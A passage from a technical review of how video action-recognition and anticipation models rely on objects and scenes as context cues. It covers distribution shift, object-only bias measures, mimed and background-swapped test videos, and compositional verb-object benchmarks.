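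### Frequencies, new actions and broken links

A model trained in the first setting of the table will keep giving disc dog a probability of about 83% whenever a collie is the only cue. This is too high in all the other settings, but both the reason and what would help differ from row to row.

In the third row, only the frequency of each action differs from the row above. A border collie is still as likely as before to appear in a given disc dog video or a given dog-walking video. Dataset builders routinely create this kind of shift. For example, Carreira and colleagues collected between 450 and 1,000 training clips for every Kinetics-600 class, regardless of how common the activity is in life. Someone who knows the new frequencies can correct for them without retraining the model.

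Adding agility and flyball introduces new actions. The breed shares for the old actions are unchanged, but a model with no output for agility can't predict correctly at an agility event. At best, it can assign a low probability to every action it does have an output for.

In the last row, the link between cue and action has changed. Border collies have become as rare in disc dog as in the other two activities, so seeing one no longer helps predict which activity comes next. Correcting for class frequencies would not help, because they are the same as in the first row. Fixing the model requires new evidence about which breeds take part in disc dog.

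Sundby and colleagues' data show a mild change of this last sort. Border collies made up 19.1% of agility dogs in North America and 29.9% elsewhere. With everything else in the five-activity example held fixed, when a border collie appears, the activity would be disc dog 47% of the time in North America and 43% of the time elsewhere. In this example, this regional difference matters much less than how often people walk their dogs.

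Under the formal definition, the breed is unstable in every one of these cases, since $P(\text{disc dog}\mid\text{collie})$ has changed. A required object can be unstable too. Suppose a disc is visible beforehand in 90% of disc dog videos and in 1% of dog-walking and dog-grooming videos. If the three activities are equally common, a visible disc means disc dog 98% of the time. If dog-walking becomes 100 times as common as the other two, the figure falls to 47%. Few people would call the disc a spurious clue to disc dog, and most of the problem goes away once the model has the right activity frequencies. Calling a cue spurious is therefore of limited use without specifying what changed.

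### Detection failure and association failure

So far the calculations have assumed that the model knows whether a border collie is there. A real model has only a detector's report, which can be wrong. Detection failure and association failure therefore affect different parts of a prediction. Let $r$ be the detector's report and $c$ whether a collie is really present. If the report carries no information about the action beyond what the dog itself carries, then in environment $e$

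$$P(a\mid r,e)=\sum_{c} P(a\mid c,e)\,P(c\mid r,e).$$

A detection failure (the model misses the cue) affects the second factor, and an association failure (the cue no longer predicts the same action) affects the first.

Suppose, in the example with three equally common activities, that the detector finds 90% of the border collies in familiar footage and wrongly reports one in 2% of the videos that have none. Of the videos where it reports a collie, 78% show disc dog, slightly less than the 83% of videos that actually contain a collie. On a cheap camera filming at dusk, suppose the detector finds only 40% of the collies and gives a false report in 10% of the other videos. Half of its reports are then false, and only 52% of the videos where it reports a collie show disc dog.

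In the new videos, a border collie that is actually present still precedes disc dog 83% of the time. But anyone who compared only the model's detections with the actions that followed would see a weaker link, and might conclude that the breed had been a spurious cue. To find out whether it was, people would have to mark the border collies in the new videos by hand, then check separately how often the detector finds a marked dog and how often a marked dog precedes disc dog.

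The two failures need different fixes. Better detection would restore performance on the dusk camera's footage, but it would not help a model that correctly detects a border collie in an agility ring and then predicts disc dog. It might even make that error more common, since a model that missed the dog would be less likely to predict disc dog. Both failures can also occur together, for example if the new camera hangs over the agility ring.

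### The case for using context

A model should still take the border collie into account. Even in the third row of the table, where a collie means disc dog only 8% of the time, seeing one makes disc dog more than eight times as likely as it was before. The model errs when it treats that 8% as 83%. People also use context, and react faster when an object appears in its expected surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues note that people depend on context much less than networks do.

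Eastwood and colleagues argue that a model can keep its unstable features if it adjusts how it uses them in each new setting. One of their artificial datasets has a yes-or-no answer and two clues. The stable clue agrees with the answer 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable clue agrees 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A model trained the ordinary way relied on the unstable clue and scored 9.9% on the test. Invariant risk minimization used only the stable clue and scored 74.9%. Eastwood and colleagues' own method scored 89.2% because it reversed the unstable clue, which was wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

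The method discovers the reversal without being given any correct answers from the new environment. It first uses the stable clue to guess an answer for each example, then looks at how the unstable clue relates to those guesses. The guesses contain errors, but the size of the error rate is known from training. In a simplified version where the guesses are right 75% of the time for both answers, examples on which the unstable clue reads "yes" would get the guess "yes" 30% of the time. The correction is

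$$\frac{0.30+0.75-1}{0.75+0.75-1}=0.10,$$

which recovers the true 10%. The model can then combine both clues with suitable weights.

This only works if the stable clue carries some information about the answer in the new environment. The proof also requires the two clues to be independent once the answer is known, although the method did well (88.6%) on a second artificial dataset that violates this condition. The gains on real images were smaller. On the sketches in PACS, a dataset of images in several styles, the adjustment raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%, and on a medical dataset all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned. Recalibrating an unstable cue can therefore help a lot when the setting fits the theory, but may help only a little otherwise.

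The argument for keeping context is stronger for anticipation than for recognition. A recognition model that ignored the breed, the field and the spectators could still use the movement itself, and a dog leaping for a disc looks much the same in any park. An anticipation model has to predict the action before it starts. If it discarded every context cue that might mislead, it would have only the preparation for the action to use, and five seconds ahead there may be little of that.

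But the missing movement also makes the recalibration harder, because it needs a stable clue to learn from. In theory even a very weak clue is enough, given enough unlabelled video. Eastwood and colleagues calculate the efficiency of learning from guesses, relative to learning from true answers, by adding the guesses' accuracies on the two possible answers and subtracting one. Guesses that are right 75% of the time on both answers give 0.5. Guesses that are right 55% of the time give 0.1, so the model would need roughly ten times as many examples as with true answers. The independence condition is also doubtful for dogs, because a border collie may wait for a throw in a different posture from a Labrador.

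Anticipation has one advantage here because the action comes into view a few seconds after each prediction, and a recognition model could then label it. Over time, these labels would show whether border collies at the new site still precede disc dog. But the labels would be only as accurate as the recognition model, which may also rely on the collie.

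## How much can be predicted from objects and scenes alone?

A sufficiency test measures how accurately a model can predict an activity from context alone. Researchers remove the person or the movement from the videos and train a model on what is left. The 37.0% that Miech and colleagues got from object and scene scores on ActivityNet is one such result. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) instead edited the pixels, masking every person in the Kinetics videos, and retrained a recognition model on the rest. In two of their masked frames, taken from videos of parasailing and tractor driving, the activity is still easy to guess.

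A high score in such a test shows that a shortcut is available, but a model trained on full videos may not use it. In the coffee example, the mug alone was enough, but model B didn't use it. The cue may also work outside the dataset. For example, a piano is a good sign of "playing piano" almost anywhere.

### Representation bias

*RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) named the underlying problem representation bias. A dataset has this bias if a model can do well on it using a representation other than the one the task is supposed to require. A representation is the information about the video available to the model, such as a list of objects. Researchers normally keep whichever method scores highest, and Li and colleagues argue that this can lead to the right representation only if the dataset is free of such bias.

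Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, measure the bias using notation adapted from Li and colleagues. For a dataset $D$ of $N$ videos and a representation $\phi$, it is

$$M(D,\phi)=\max_{\gamma_\phi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}M(v_n,\gamma_\phi),$$

where $\gamma_\phi$ is a model that receives only $\phi$, and $M(v_n,\gamma_\phi)$ is 1 if that model labels video $v_n$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In words, it is the best accuracy that any model could reach from that information alone.

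Suppose a test set has 100 clips, each with one visible object:

| Visible object | Next action | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| onion | cut onion | 30 |
| onion | take onion | 20 |
| mug | open fridge | 35 |
| mug | wash mug | 15 |

The best rule predicts "cut onion" for an onion and "open fridge" for a mug, and it is right in 65 of the 100 clips. No model that receives only the object can do better, so the object bias is 65%. Always guessing "open fridge" would be right in 35 clips, so knowing the object raises accuracy by 30 percentage points.

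Nobody can search over all possible models to find the highest accuracy that object lists allow on real videos. That maximum would also be meaningless when every test video has a different list, because some rule would match each list to its correct label and score 100%. Shvetsova and colleagues therefore use one strong model that has no access to the test labels. The result may be too low, since a better model might predict more accurately from the same lists.

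A dataset can be hard to predict from objects and scenes alone and still be a poor test of generalisation. Li and colleagues built Diving48, a set of clips showing 48 kinds of dive, to limit bias towards objects and scenes, so a model has to follow the diver's movements to tell the dives apart. But *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) points out that the dataset doesn't test whether a model can recognise a dive at an unseen site.

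### Turning videos into lists of objects

Masking people can leave visible artefacts and may still reveal some information about the person. For example, a mask that follows the outline of the body shows the posture. Shvetsova and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the video with text.

The method takes eight evenly spaced frames from each video. A vision-language model, which generates text about images, describes how the objects in each frame relate to each other. A language model then extracts a list of objects and a separate list of activities from the description. It also removes the objects from the activities to leave only verbs. A third model turns each text into a vector that can be compared with the vectors for the action labels.

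To check the lists, seven people looked at 100 frames from UCF101, a collection of clips showing 101 actions. They confirmed 667 of the 761 listed objects. Shvetsova and colleagues then reviewed the other 94 and classed 45, or 6% of the total, as things the model had made up. They also acknowledge that some information about the activity may end up in the object lists. The lists could also miss cues that the model doesn't name, such as a watermark or a characteristic camera angle that reveals the label.

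### Common-sense bias and dataset bias

Shvetsova and colleagues use the same object list in two ways. First, without training on the dataset, they predict the label whose vector is closest to the list's vector. They call the resulting accuracy common-sense bias, and their example is a piano that suggests "playing piano". Second, they train a linear classifier on the object lists and labels of the training videos. This measures dataset bias, which includes links that are hard to guess in advance, such as mirrors and bouquets of flowers appearing with "apply makeup".

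They applied the first method to 12 datasets and the second to the six with action labels. The other six contain captioned clips. The task there is to find the video that matches a caption, and the score is the share of captions for which the right video ranks first.

| Dataset | Task | Objects only, untrained | Objects only, trained | Share of test set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | action label | 63.3% | 80.3% | 73% |
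| Kinetics-400 | action label | 45.9% | 60.7% | 55% |
| Kinetics-600 | action label | 41.8% | 60.4% | 55% |
| Kinetics-700 | action label | 37.0% | 52.3% | 48% |
| Moments in Time | action label | 21.0% | 27.8% | 24% |
| Something-Something | action label | 5.3% | 13.6% | 7% |
| MSR-VTT | caption | 32.1% | – | 28% |
| Spoken Moments in Time | caption | 29.8% | – | 36% |
| DiDeMo | caption | 27.0% | – | 23% |
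| ActivityNet | caption | 24.8% | – | 20% |
| LSMDC | caption | 13.6% | – | 11% |
| YouCook2 | caption | 7.9% | – | 6% |

(The last column belongs to the next step. The ActivityNet score is for matching captions, so it isn't comparable with the 37.0% of Miech and colleagues.)

Object lists do well on Kinetics-400. A linear classifier given only object names labels 60.7% of the videos correctly. A version of All-in-one, one of the video models that Shvetsova and colleagues tested, reached 66.9% using the frames themselves.

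Which dataset looks most biased depends on whether scores are compared with chance. UCF101 has the highest score in the table, 80.3%, but also the fewest actions. Its score is about 81 times the accuracy of a random guess among 101 actions. The trained score is about 243 times chance on Kinetics-400 and, despite a lower raw score, about 366 times chance on Kinetics-700.

On Kinetics-400, verbs alone score 24.8% before training, against 45.9% for objects. The gap is partly due to how the classes are named, since a model given only the verb "play" can't tell playing piano from playing violin. Something-Something's labels don't specify the object, and there verbs score slightly higher than objects (5.8% against 5.3%).

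Training on the dataset raises every object-only score, which Shvetsova and colleagues take as a sign that actions are linked to unrelated objects in the training videos. Some of the increase probably does come from such links, but training also teaches the classifier how common each action is and which objects it requires, if the untrained method missed them. The 14.8-point gain on Kinetics-400 therefore does not measure the effect of spurious cues alone.

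Common-sense bias may be harmful too. A text model trained on enough web pages might link border collies with disc dog without any video, and that link could be spurious even though it would count as common sense.

All of these are recognition scores. The eight frames cover the whole clip, including the action, so a list can contain objects that an anticipation model wouldn't see because they appear only after the action starts.

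### Test sets without the easy videos

Shvetsova and colleagues also used the object lists to build harder test sets. For each action dataset, they trained nine versions of the object-only classifier and removed every test video that all nine labelled correctly. This removed 73% of the UCF101 test set but only 7% of Something-Something. For the captioned datasets, they did the same with nine untrained versions. They then compared 30 video models on the full and reduced sets.

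Scores fell for all the models, and the gaps between models often widened. On Kinetics-400, All-in-one dropped from 66.9% to 42.6%, and a large version of InternVid dropped from 81.9% to 64.7%.

Some rankings changed too. On MSR-VTT, one version of the model Unmasked Teacher rose from eighth of 17 to a tie for third, and one version of InternVid fell from fifth to eleventh. The top two stayed the same. The models that moved had started within a few points of each other, so the choice of test videos matters most when scores are close.

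Shvetsova and colleagues conclude that current models rely heavily on objects, All-in-one most of all, and that larger models are less affected in action classification but more affected for captions. The drops in score are weaker evidence for this than they look. A video with a large, well-lit piano is easy for an object-only classifier, but it is probably also easy for a model that follows the player's hands, so removing that video lowers both models' scores.

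The size of the drop also depends on how accurate a model was to begin with. The Kinetics-400 scores imply that All-in-one got about 13% of the removed videos wrong and 57% of the remaining ones, a ratio of about four, while the large InternVid got about 4% and 35% wrong, a ratio of about nine. All-in-one depends more on easy objects when measured by the drop in accuracy, but InternVid does when measured by the ratio of error rates.

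Part of the drop comes from a change in the mix of actions, because some classes lose far more videos than others. Shvetsova and colleagues made a second version that removes the same number of videos but keeps each class's share of the test set. On that version, All-in-one drops by 16.1 points instead of 24.3.

To find out whether a model uses the objects, researchers have to change them and see whether its predictions change, as conflict tests do.

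### Anticipation from a single frame

Anticipation has its own version of the test, in which the model gets one frame instead of a video. Benavent-Lledo, Bacharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Action Anticipation at a Glimpse*, built a model called AAG that predicts the next action from a frame taken one second before it starts. AAG can use three inputs:

- The image itself, which a pretrained network called DINOv2 turns into a list of numbers.
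- A depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. A second network estimates it from the same image.
- The names of the last three to seven actions, which a small language model turns into numbers. In training these are the true labels, and in realistic tests they come from a recogniser that also works on single frames.

A month later, Benavent-Lledo, Bacharidis and colleagues (2026) presented an improved version, AAG+, in *Understanding Multimodal Complementarity for Single-Frame Action Anticipation*. They used a stronger image network, picked a sharper frame when the last one was blurred, and added deliberate errors to the action history during training.

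Both models were tested on three collections of assembly videos. IKEA-ASM has 33 actions and shows people putting furniture together. Meccano has 61 actions, filmed by head cameras on people building a toy motorbike. Assembly101 has 1,380 fine-grained actions and shows people assembling and taking apart toy vehicles without fixed instructions. The table gives top-1 accuracy for IKEA-ASM and Meccano and mean top-5 recall for Assembly101, the main measures in both papers.

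| Model and input | IKEA-ASM | Meccano | Assembly101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-Unrolling LSTM, 14 frames | 26.4% | 24.1% | 1.0% |
| TempAgg, 37 frames | 26.9% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| Anticipative Video Transformer, 10 frames | 27.1% | 27.4% | 17.0% |
| VLMAH, 8 frames and recognised history | 52.3% | 29.1% | 25.1% |
| AAG, image | 34.4% | 27.2% | 8.0% |
| AAG, image, depth and recognised history | 44.7% | 26.4% | 8.9% |
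| AAG+, image | 37.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% |
| AAG+, image and depth | 38.2% | 27.2% | 3.9% |
| AAG+, recognised history | 48.0% | 26.4% | 13.0% |
| AAG+, image, depth and recognised history | 51.3% | 27.2% | 12.9% |
| AAG+, true history | 63.6% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| AAG+, image, depth and true history | 65.9% | 33.2% | 36.7% |

Benavent-Lledo and colleagues conclude that a single frame with the right additions can compete with video, especially when the steps are predictable. On IKEA-ASM, the image alone beats three video models by at least seven points.

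But AAG's lead is weak evidence about the value of motion. In the AAG experiments, four combinations of input and network all score 26.33% on IKEA-ASM, which is almost certainly the score for always predicting the most common action. The three video models that use no action history score within a point of that. One of the four combinations is AAG with the older image network that the Anticipative Video Transformer used in this comparison, so AAG's advantage seems to come from its better image network.

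A fairer comparison is between the one-frame and 16-frame versions of AAG, using the same image network. On IKEA-ASM, with images alone, the 16-frame version scored 36.6% and the one-frame version 34.4%. With all three inputs, they scored 46.0% and 44.7%. On Assembly101, with all three inputs, the extra frames raised recall from 8.9% to 11.2%. These gains are small, although Benavent-Lledo and colleagues say they didn't try to optimize the video version.

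On Meccano, the image appears to have contributed nothing. Top-1 accuracy is 27.21% for AAG and AAG+, with or without depth, and for AAG with 16 frames. Mean top-5 recall is about 8.3% in every case. A model that always predicted the same five actions would get that score if 60 of the 61 actions occurred in the test videos, because its recall would be 100% for those five and zero for the other 55. The Anticipative Video Transformer has almost the same top-1 accuracy, but its recall is 32.1%, so it must have learned something that the single-frame model did not.

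Even where the image helps, as on IKEA-ASM, the gain can't be credited to objects alone. A frame taken a second before the action also shows the person's posture and hand position. If someone is already bending towards a shelf with one hand out, "pick up shelf" is an easy guess. Testing objects alone would require erasing the person from the frame, as Weinzaepfel and Rogez did for recognition.

### Depth and the history of past actions

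Adding depth to the image raised accuracy on IKEA-ASM by 4.4 points for AAG but only 0.8 for AAG+. The depth map is computed from the image, so it can only make the scene's layout easier for the model to use, not add new evidence about the scene. A stronger image network probably benefits less from this.

The history of past actions matters much more than the image. On IKEA-ASM, AAG+ scores 48.0% from the recognised history and 37.4% from the image, though the recognised history contains some visual information because the recogniser uses images. With the true history and no image, accuracy is 63.6%, and adding the image and depth raises it to 65.9%. On Assembly101, adding the image and depth to the true history lowers recall from 38.5% to 36.7%.

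An unreliable action history can be worse than none. Benavent-Lledo and colleagues used two large vision-language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, to infer the previous actions on IKEA-ASM from a single frame. With these histories, AAG+ predicted the next action correctly at best 17.5% and 22.9% of the time, respectively. Always naming the most common action would have been more accurate. When the single-frame recogniser supplied the history instead, AAG+ reached 48.9%. The researchers attributed the gap to the two models relying on what people typically do in such a scene and making too little use of what the frame showed. Replacing a tenth of the past actions with random ones during training made AAG+ more tolerant of errors in the history and raised its accuracy with the recogniser from 48.9% to 51.3%.

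A model can use past actions as a shortcut, just as it can use objects. Everyone in the Meccano dataset builds the same toy motorbike, so a model can learn which step tends to follow which without learning how the parts fit together. If another kit used the same parts in a different order, a model relying on past actions would predict the wrong step, even though the table, tools and hands looked the same.

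## Do recognition models fail when the object or scene no longer fits the action?

Changing the object or scene without changing the action is easier in recognition than in anticipation. A person playing the violin is still playing the violin if an editor replaces the concert hall with a car park. But if the editor removes the onion from a kitchen counter, "cut onion" may no longer be the right prediction, because what people do next depends on what is on the counter. The clearest evidence on context cues therefore comes from recognition models, even though they can also use the movement in the action itself.

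A model may score lower on the changed videos because the new object is associated with the wrong action, because a helpful object is missing, or because the images look unlike anything in training. A conflict test uses videos in which the object or scene is typical of one action but the movement shows another, and it counts how often the model predicts the action that matches the object or scene. For example, two models might each correctly classify 40 of 100 clips of someone raking leaves while a border collie lies on the grass. If one predicts "disc dog" in 50 of its 60 errors and the other spreads its errors over dozens of actions, only the first model's errors suggest that it relied on the dog, even though both have the same accuracy.

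### People pasted onto other backgrounds

In *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022) tested 74 models trained on Kinetics-400. Their software, the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit, removes the person from one video, fills the gap with generated background, and pastes in a person from another video. When the background video came from a different, randomly chosen action, the models named the person's action 16.8% of the time on average and the background's action 29.5% of the time. Uniform guessing among the 400 actions would match the background's action about 0.25% of the time. All 74 models named the background's action more often than the person's.

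The choice of background made a large difference. These are the results for one of the more accurate models, a version of the video network SlowFast:

| Source of the new background | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Another video of the same action | 69.6% | (same action) |
| An action with similar surroundings | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Any other action | 18.2% | 33.6% |
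| An action with very different surroundings | 15.4% | 40.0% |

Pasted videos contain artefacts, such as odd edges and mismatched lighting, and these could confuse a model whatever the background shows. The first row is a control for this. It involves the same cutting and pasting, yet accuracy is not far below the 78.1% that the model reached on the original validation videos. (The comparison is rough, because the toolkit only swaps videos in which the person fills 5% to 50% of every frame.)

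The control is imperfect, though, because the background in a same-action swap is also a cue to the right answer. SlowFast got 56.1% right on videos with the person removed, so it could have got much of the control right without recognising the pasted figure.

Chung and colleagues also placed the people on plain grey. The models scored only around 20%, so they mostly couldn't recognise the actions even without a misleading background. A wrong background lowered this only slightly, to 16.8%, so most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from removing the right background, and only a little from adding a wrong one. This is an estimate, because the two scores come from different sets of clips. The 29.5% of answers that matched the background show that the models use it to choose an answer, but not that it often overrides a movement they would otherwise have recognised. More than half of the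 answers matched neither the person nor the background.

Some of the people's actions would be hard for anyone to recognise, because the toolkit treats objects in a person's hands as background. Someone drinking coffee, for example, loses the mug and appears in the new video raising an empty hand. The test therefore can't separate the influence of handled objects from the influence of the scene.

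Changes to the models had modest effects. When the person was removed, one network kept 67.9% of its accuracy if it had been trained on eight frames per video, 68.3% if trained on five and 69.4% if trained on three. Chung and colleagues suggest that a network given fewer frames has less chance to learn movement. Pretraining another network on 65 million social media videos raised its accuracy on the pasted person's action from 17.9% to 22.1%, but the share of answers that matched the background's action also rose, from 31.6% to 32.7%.

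### Mimed actions

Mimes perform actions without the usual objects, so their videos can test recognition models without any editing. For the Mimetics dataset, Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions on stage, in the street or in party games. They kept only clips in which a human observer could recognise the action. A standard video network that scored 74.5% on ordinary Kinetics videos scored 8.6% on the mimes. In one clip, someone pretends to play the piano on a cloth-covered table, and the network predicts a back massage.

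They also tested a network that works from features of body pose. It was much worse on ordinary Kinetics videos, at 32.8%, but better on the mimes, at 14.2%. Weinzaepfel and Rogez labelled the clips by hand to see where the two networks differed:

| Mimed clips | Number | Standard network | Pose network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant object or scene is visible | 129 | 26% | 22% |
| Neither is visible | 584 | 4.5% | 12.7% |
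| The real action uses a large object | 445 | 6.7% | 17.5% |
| The real action uses a small object or none | 268 | 11.2% | 9.0% |
| Performed by a mime artist | 203 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Performed by someone else | 510 | 9.8% | 17.8% |

(The first row is calculated from the published totals.)

The standard network does worst when the mime leaves out something large, such as a guitar. It does better on brushing teeth, probably because the hand mostly hides the brush in the training videos, so the network had to learn from the hand and face. This pattern is better evidence of reliance on objects than the low overall score, because miming would be unfamiliar to the network whatever the size of the missing object.

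Missing objects don't fully explain the low accuracy. The pose network depends much less on objects, yet its accuracy falls from 17.8% to 5.4% on clips of mime artists. They exaggerate their movements, for instance by swinging the head from side to side to suggest reading a newspaper. Having to choose among 400 classes also makes the task hard, since several differ only in which food someone is eating. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained the pose network on just the 50 mimed classes, its accuracy rose from 14.2% to 25.1%.

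*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) reports that human accuracy on multiple-choice questions was only 0.4 points lower for mimed actions than for real ones. The best vision-language model in that comparison was almost perfect on real actions but scored slightly above 50% on mimed ones.

Sarkar, Beirami and Etemad (2023), in *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts*, made a fairer comparison by testing ordinary and mimed videos of the same actions. They compared seven ways of pretraining the same kind of network on Kinetics-400, one using action labels and six using unlabelled video. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each network or fine-tuned the whole network. With the simple classifier, the label-trained network scored 89.2% on ordinary videos of ten actions and 37.0% on mimes of them. Fine-tuning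 raised both scores, but the gap stayed about as large:

| Fine-tuned networks | Ordinary videos | Mimes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten actions, trained with labels | 92.7% | 41.2% |
| Ten actions, all seven methods | 92.7–95.2% | 35.3–41.2% |
| Fifty actions, trained with labels | 78.1% | 19.0% |
| Fifty actions, v-MAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Fifty actions, other five methods | 78.2–81.8% | 19.0–21.1% |

v-MAE trains a network to reconstruct videos with most of the picture hidden. Sarkar and colleagues say that v-MAE and training with labels do best on mimes because they teach a network more about change over time. The fine-tuned results only partly support this explanation. Sarkar and colleagues class another method, v-BYOL, as a weak learner of temporal patterns, but it tied with both at 41.2% on ten actions and beat training with labels on fifty.

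Networks trained on human actions were also tested on videos of animals doing similar things. Fine-tuned accuracy fell from about 92% to between 70% and 73%, a much smaller drop than for mimes. Animals look very different from people, so unfamiliar appearance alone doesn't always cause a collapse in accuracy. However, the two tests use different actions, so the drops are not strictly comparable.

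Few cameras outside theatres record mimes, so these scores don't predict how often a model will fail in use. In most Mimetics clips the context is also missing rather than misleading, which means that there is no suggested action to count. (One clear conflict is a clip of footballers who celebrate a goal by pretending to bowl, which a standard network labels as shooting at goal.)

### Familiar verbs with new objects

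Materzynska, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Something-Else*, avoided both pasting and miming by changing which videos go into training and which into testing. They used the second version of Something-Something, with its 174 prescribed movements and freely chosen objects. They divided the common objects into groups A and B, and the actions into groups 1 and 2:

| | Objects A | Objects B |
|---|---|---|
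| Actions 1 | training | test |
| Actions 2 | test | training |

A model might learn "moving something up" from videos of cups and "tearing something" from videos of paper, then be tested on a video of a sheet of paper moving up. The test uses actions and object groups that all appear in training, but in new combinations.

For comparison, Materzynska and colleagues split the same videos at random, keeping the number of training clips the same. I3D, a standard video network, scored 61.7% on the random split and 46.8% on the new combinations. The test uses unedited videos of ordinary actions, and a smaller training set doesn't explain the 15-point drop.

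They also built a network that receives only the positions and sizes of boxes that annotators drew around the hands and objects, with no information about color or texture. It scored 54.0% on the random split and 47.1% on the new combinations. The boxes still carry some information about the object, since a cup and a sheet of paper differ in size and shape. But the 6.9-point drop suggests that part of I3D's loss comes from something other than the objects' appearance, such as people moving differently when they handle different things.

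In a more extreme experiment, the only object in the training videos was a box. I3D scored 14.7% on videos with other objects. Because the object never changed during training, I3D can't have learned to link particular objects with particular actions, so its low score must come from the unfamiliar objects and the small training set of 6,560 videos. The network that works from boxes drawn around hands and objects scored 28.5% when each box was also labeled as a hand or an object.

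With boxes from an automatic detector, the box-based network still beat I3D in the one-object experiment (20.3% against 14.7%) but did worse than I3D on the main test (34.1% against 46.8%, without the added signal). Its accuracy fell in both cases when the positions were less exact. Materzynska and colleagues give examples of I3D's wrong answers but don't count how many name an action that usually goes with the object.

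### The drawer study

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) did that count in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*. In their task, the model has to name both the verb and the object when it has seen each in training but never the two together. For example, it might have seen drawers opening and doors closing, and then have to recognise a drawer closing.

Their smallest experiment used four objects (a book, a remote control, a glass and a bottle) and four movements (up, down, left to right and right to left). In training, each movement occurred with just one object, in 40 clips. In the test, the objects also occurred with the other movements. The model was a video version of CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions. On the new combinations, it still recognised most of the objects, but its accuracy on movements fell below the 25% expected from random guessing.

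A model that was merely confused by the new combinations should score about 25%. To do worse, it has to be wrong systematically. Suppose that it answers with the object's training verb in a share $s$ of the clips and guesses evenly in the rest. The training verb is always wrong here, so

$$\text{verb accuracy}=s\cdot 0+(1-s)\cdot\tfrac14 .$$

A model that followed the object half the time would score 12.5%. The below-chance result is therefore good evidence that the object misled the model, and unfamiliar images can't easily explain it. A network with no pretraining also fell below chance, so this effect doesn't depend on CLIP's pretraining.

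The training set is deliberately extreme in that the object and the movement predict the verb label equally well. Ahn and colleagues argue that models rely on the object because it is easier to learn. On a balanced set of ten verbs and ten objects, where the object did not predict the verb, a network trained from scratch learned to recognise the objects faster and more accurately than the verbs.

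#### Opening and closing, taking and putting

Ahn and colleagues then used two realistic benchmarks. Sth-com is an existing set of 79,000 Something-Something videos with 161 verbs and 248 objects. EK100-com is a new benchmark built from EPIC-KITCHENS-100. To make it, they dropped rare verb-object pairs and verified that almost every pair in the validation videos also occurred in the training videos. They then took half the pairs at random and swapped their videos between training and evaluation. EK100-com has 81 verbs and 216 objects, but only 1,320 of the 17,496 possible pairs. Of these 1,320 pairs, 187 never appear in training, and they supply 5,258 of the 9,455 test clips. The same kitchens can appear in both training and test because the videos are split by pair rather than by household.

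The random draw removed some ordinary actions from training, including "put knife" and "take plate". Ahn and colleagues list the worst failures of C2C, an earlier method for this task. In the eight cases below, the most common wrong answer was the right object with the opposite verb. The clip counts are calculated from the published error rates.

| Action, never seen in training | Test clips | Errors | Most common wrong answer |
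|---|---|---|---|
| closing drawer | 87 | 60 | opening drawer (31) |
| unfolding paper | 313 | 140 | folding paper (80) |
| put knife | 421 | 340 | take knife (81) |
| put lid | 395 | 303 | take lid (44) |
| put spatula | 190 | 131 | take spatula (42) |
| put cup | 205 | 115 | take cup (25) |
| take plate | 555 | 259 | put plate (70) |
| take salt | 105 | 74 | put salt (9) |

"Opening" is the verb that occurs most often with drawers in the training videos, in 36.8% of them. The model gave this answer in 31 of its 60 errors on closing drawers, or 52%. (Ahn and colleagues write 36% of the errors, which seems to be the share of all 87 clips.)

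In the kitchen rows, the model mistakes putting for taking with knives and lids, and taking for putting with plates and salt. The direction of the error depends on which verb and object appeared together in the training videos, as one would expect if the model had linked particular verbs with particular objects. A general preference for "take" would produce errors in only one direction.

But the object alone doesn't determine the model's prediction. The most common verb for paper in training is "tearing just a little bit", yet the model usually mistook unfolding for folding. It seems to have recognised the rough kind of movement but not its direction, and chosen the version it had seen with that object in training. In support of this, when Ahn and colleagues reversed the order of the frames, the model's internal description of the verb hardly changed (a similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical).

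These failures are also hand-picked. Across the six kitchen rows, the reverse verb accounts for only about 22% of the errors. Some of the other bad cases in the kitchen benchmark were not verb errors. For example, the model never recognised "wash sink" and most often answered "wash top".

As a broader measure, Ahn and colleagues counted how many of the wrong answers on unseen pairs were pairs from the training set. On Sth-com, this share rose from 53% to 63% as C2C trained, and the share that were especially frequent training pairs rose from 26% to 29%. The shares themselves are hard to interpret, because most pairs outside the training set are absurd (unfolding a battery, for instance) and even a model with no shortcut would avoid them. Their increase during training is more informative, and the accuracy gap between seen and unseen pairs grew at the same time.

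#### RCORE

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, RCORE, changes the training in two ways. The first adds artificial examples of missing pairs. The method finds the moving region in each frame $X^k$ of a video, marks it with a mask $M^k$, and blends in a still frame $X'$ from a video of a different object:

$$\tilde X^k=(1-\lambda M^k)\odot X^k+\lambda M^k\odot X' .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$, which is at most one half, sets the strength of the blend. A closing door with a faint drawer over it becomes a partial example of "closing drawer". A penalty applies whenever a frequent pair with the same verb or the same object scores above the new pair or too close to it.

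The second change penalizes the model if its description of the verb stays similar when the video runs backwards, and also if it confidently predicts a verb from shuffled frames. The reversal penalty suits opening and closing better than shaking or stirring, which look much the same in reverse.

The table shows how often the models named both the verb and the object correctly. InternVideo2 is a network pretrained on video, unlike CLIP.

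| Benchmark and network | Seen pairs, C2C | Seen pairs, RCORE | Unseen pairs, C2C | Unseen pairs, RCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sth-com, CLIP | 46.3% | 45.0% | 30.1% | 33.9% |
| Sth-com, InternVideo2 | 51.5% | 50.2% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| EK100-com, CLIP | 42.7% | 39.7% | 21.6% | 28.4% |
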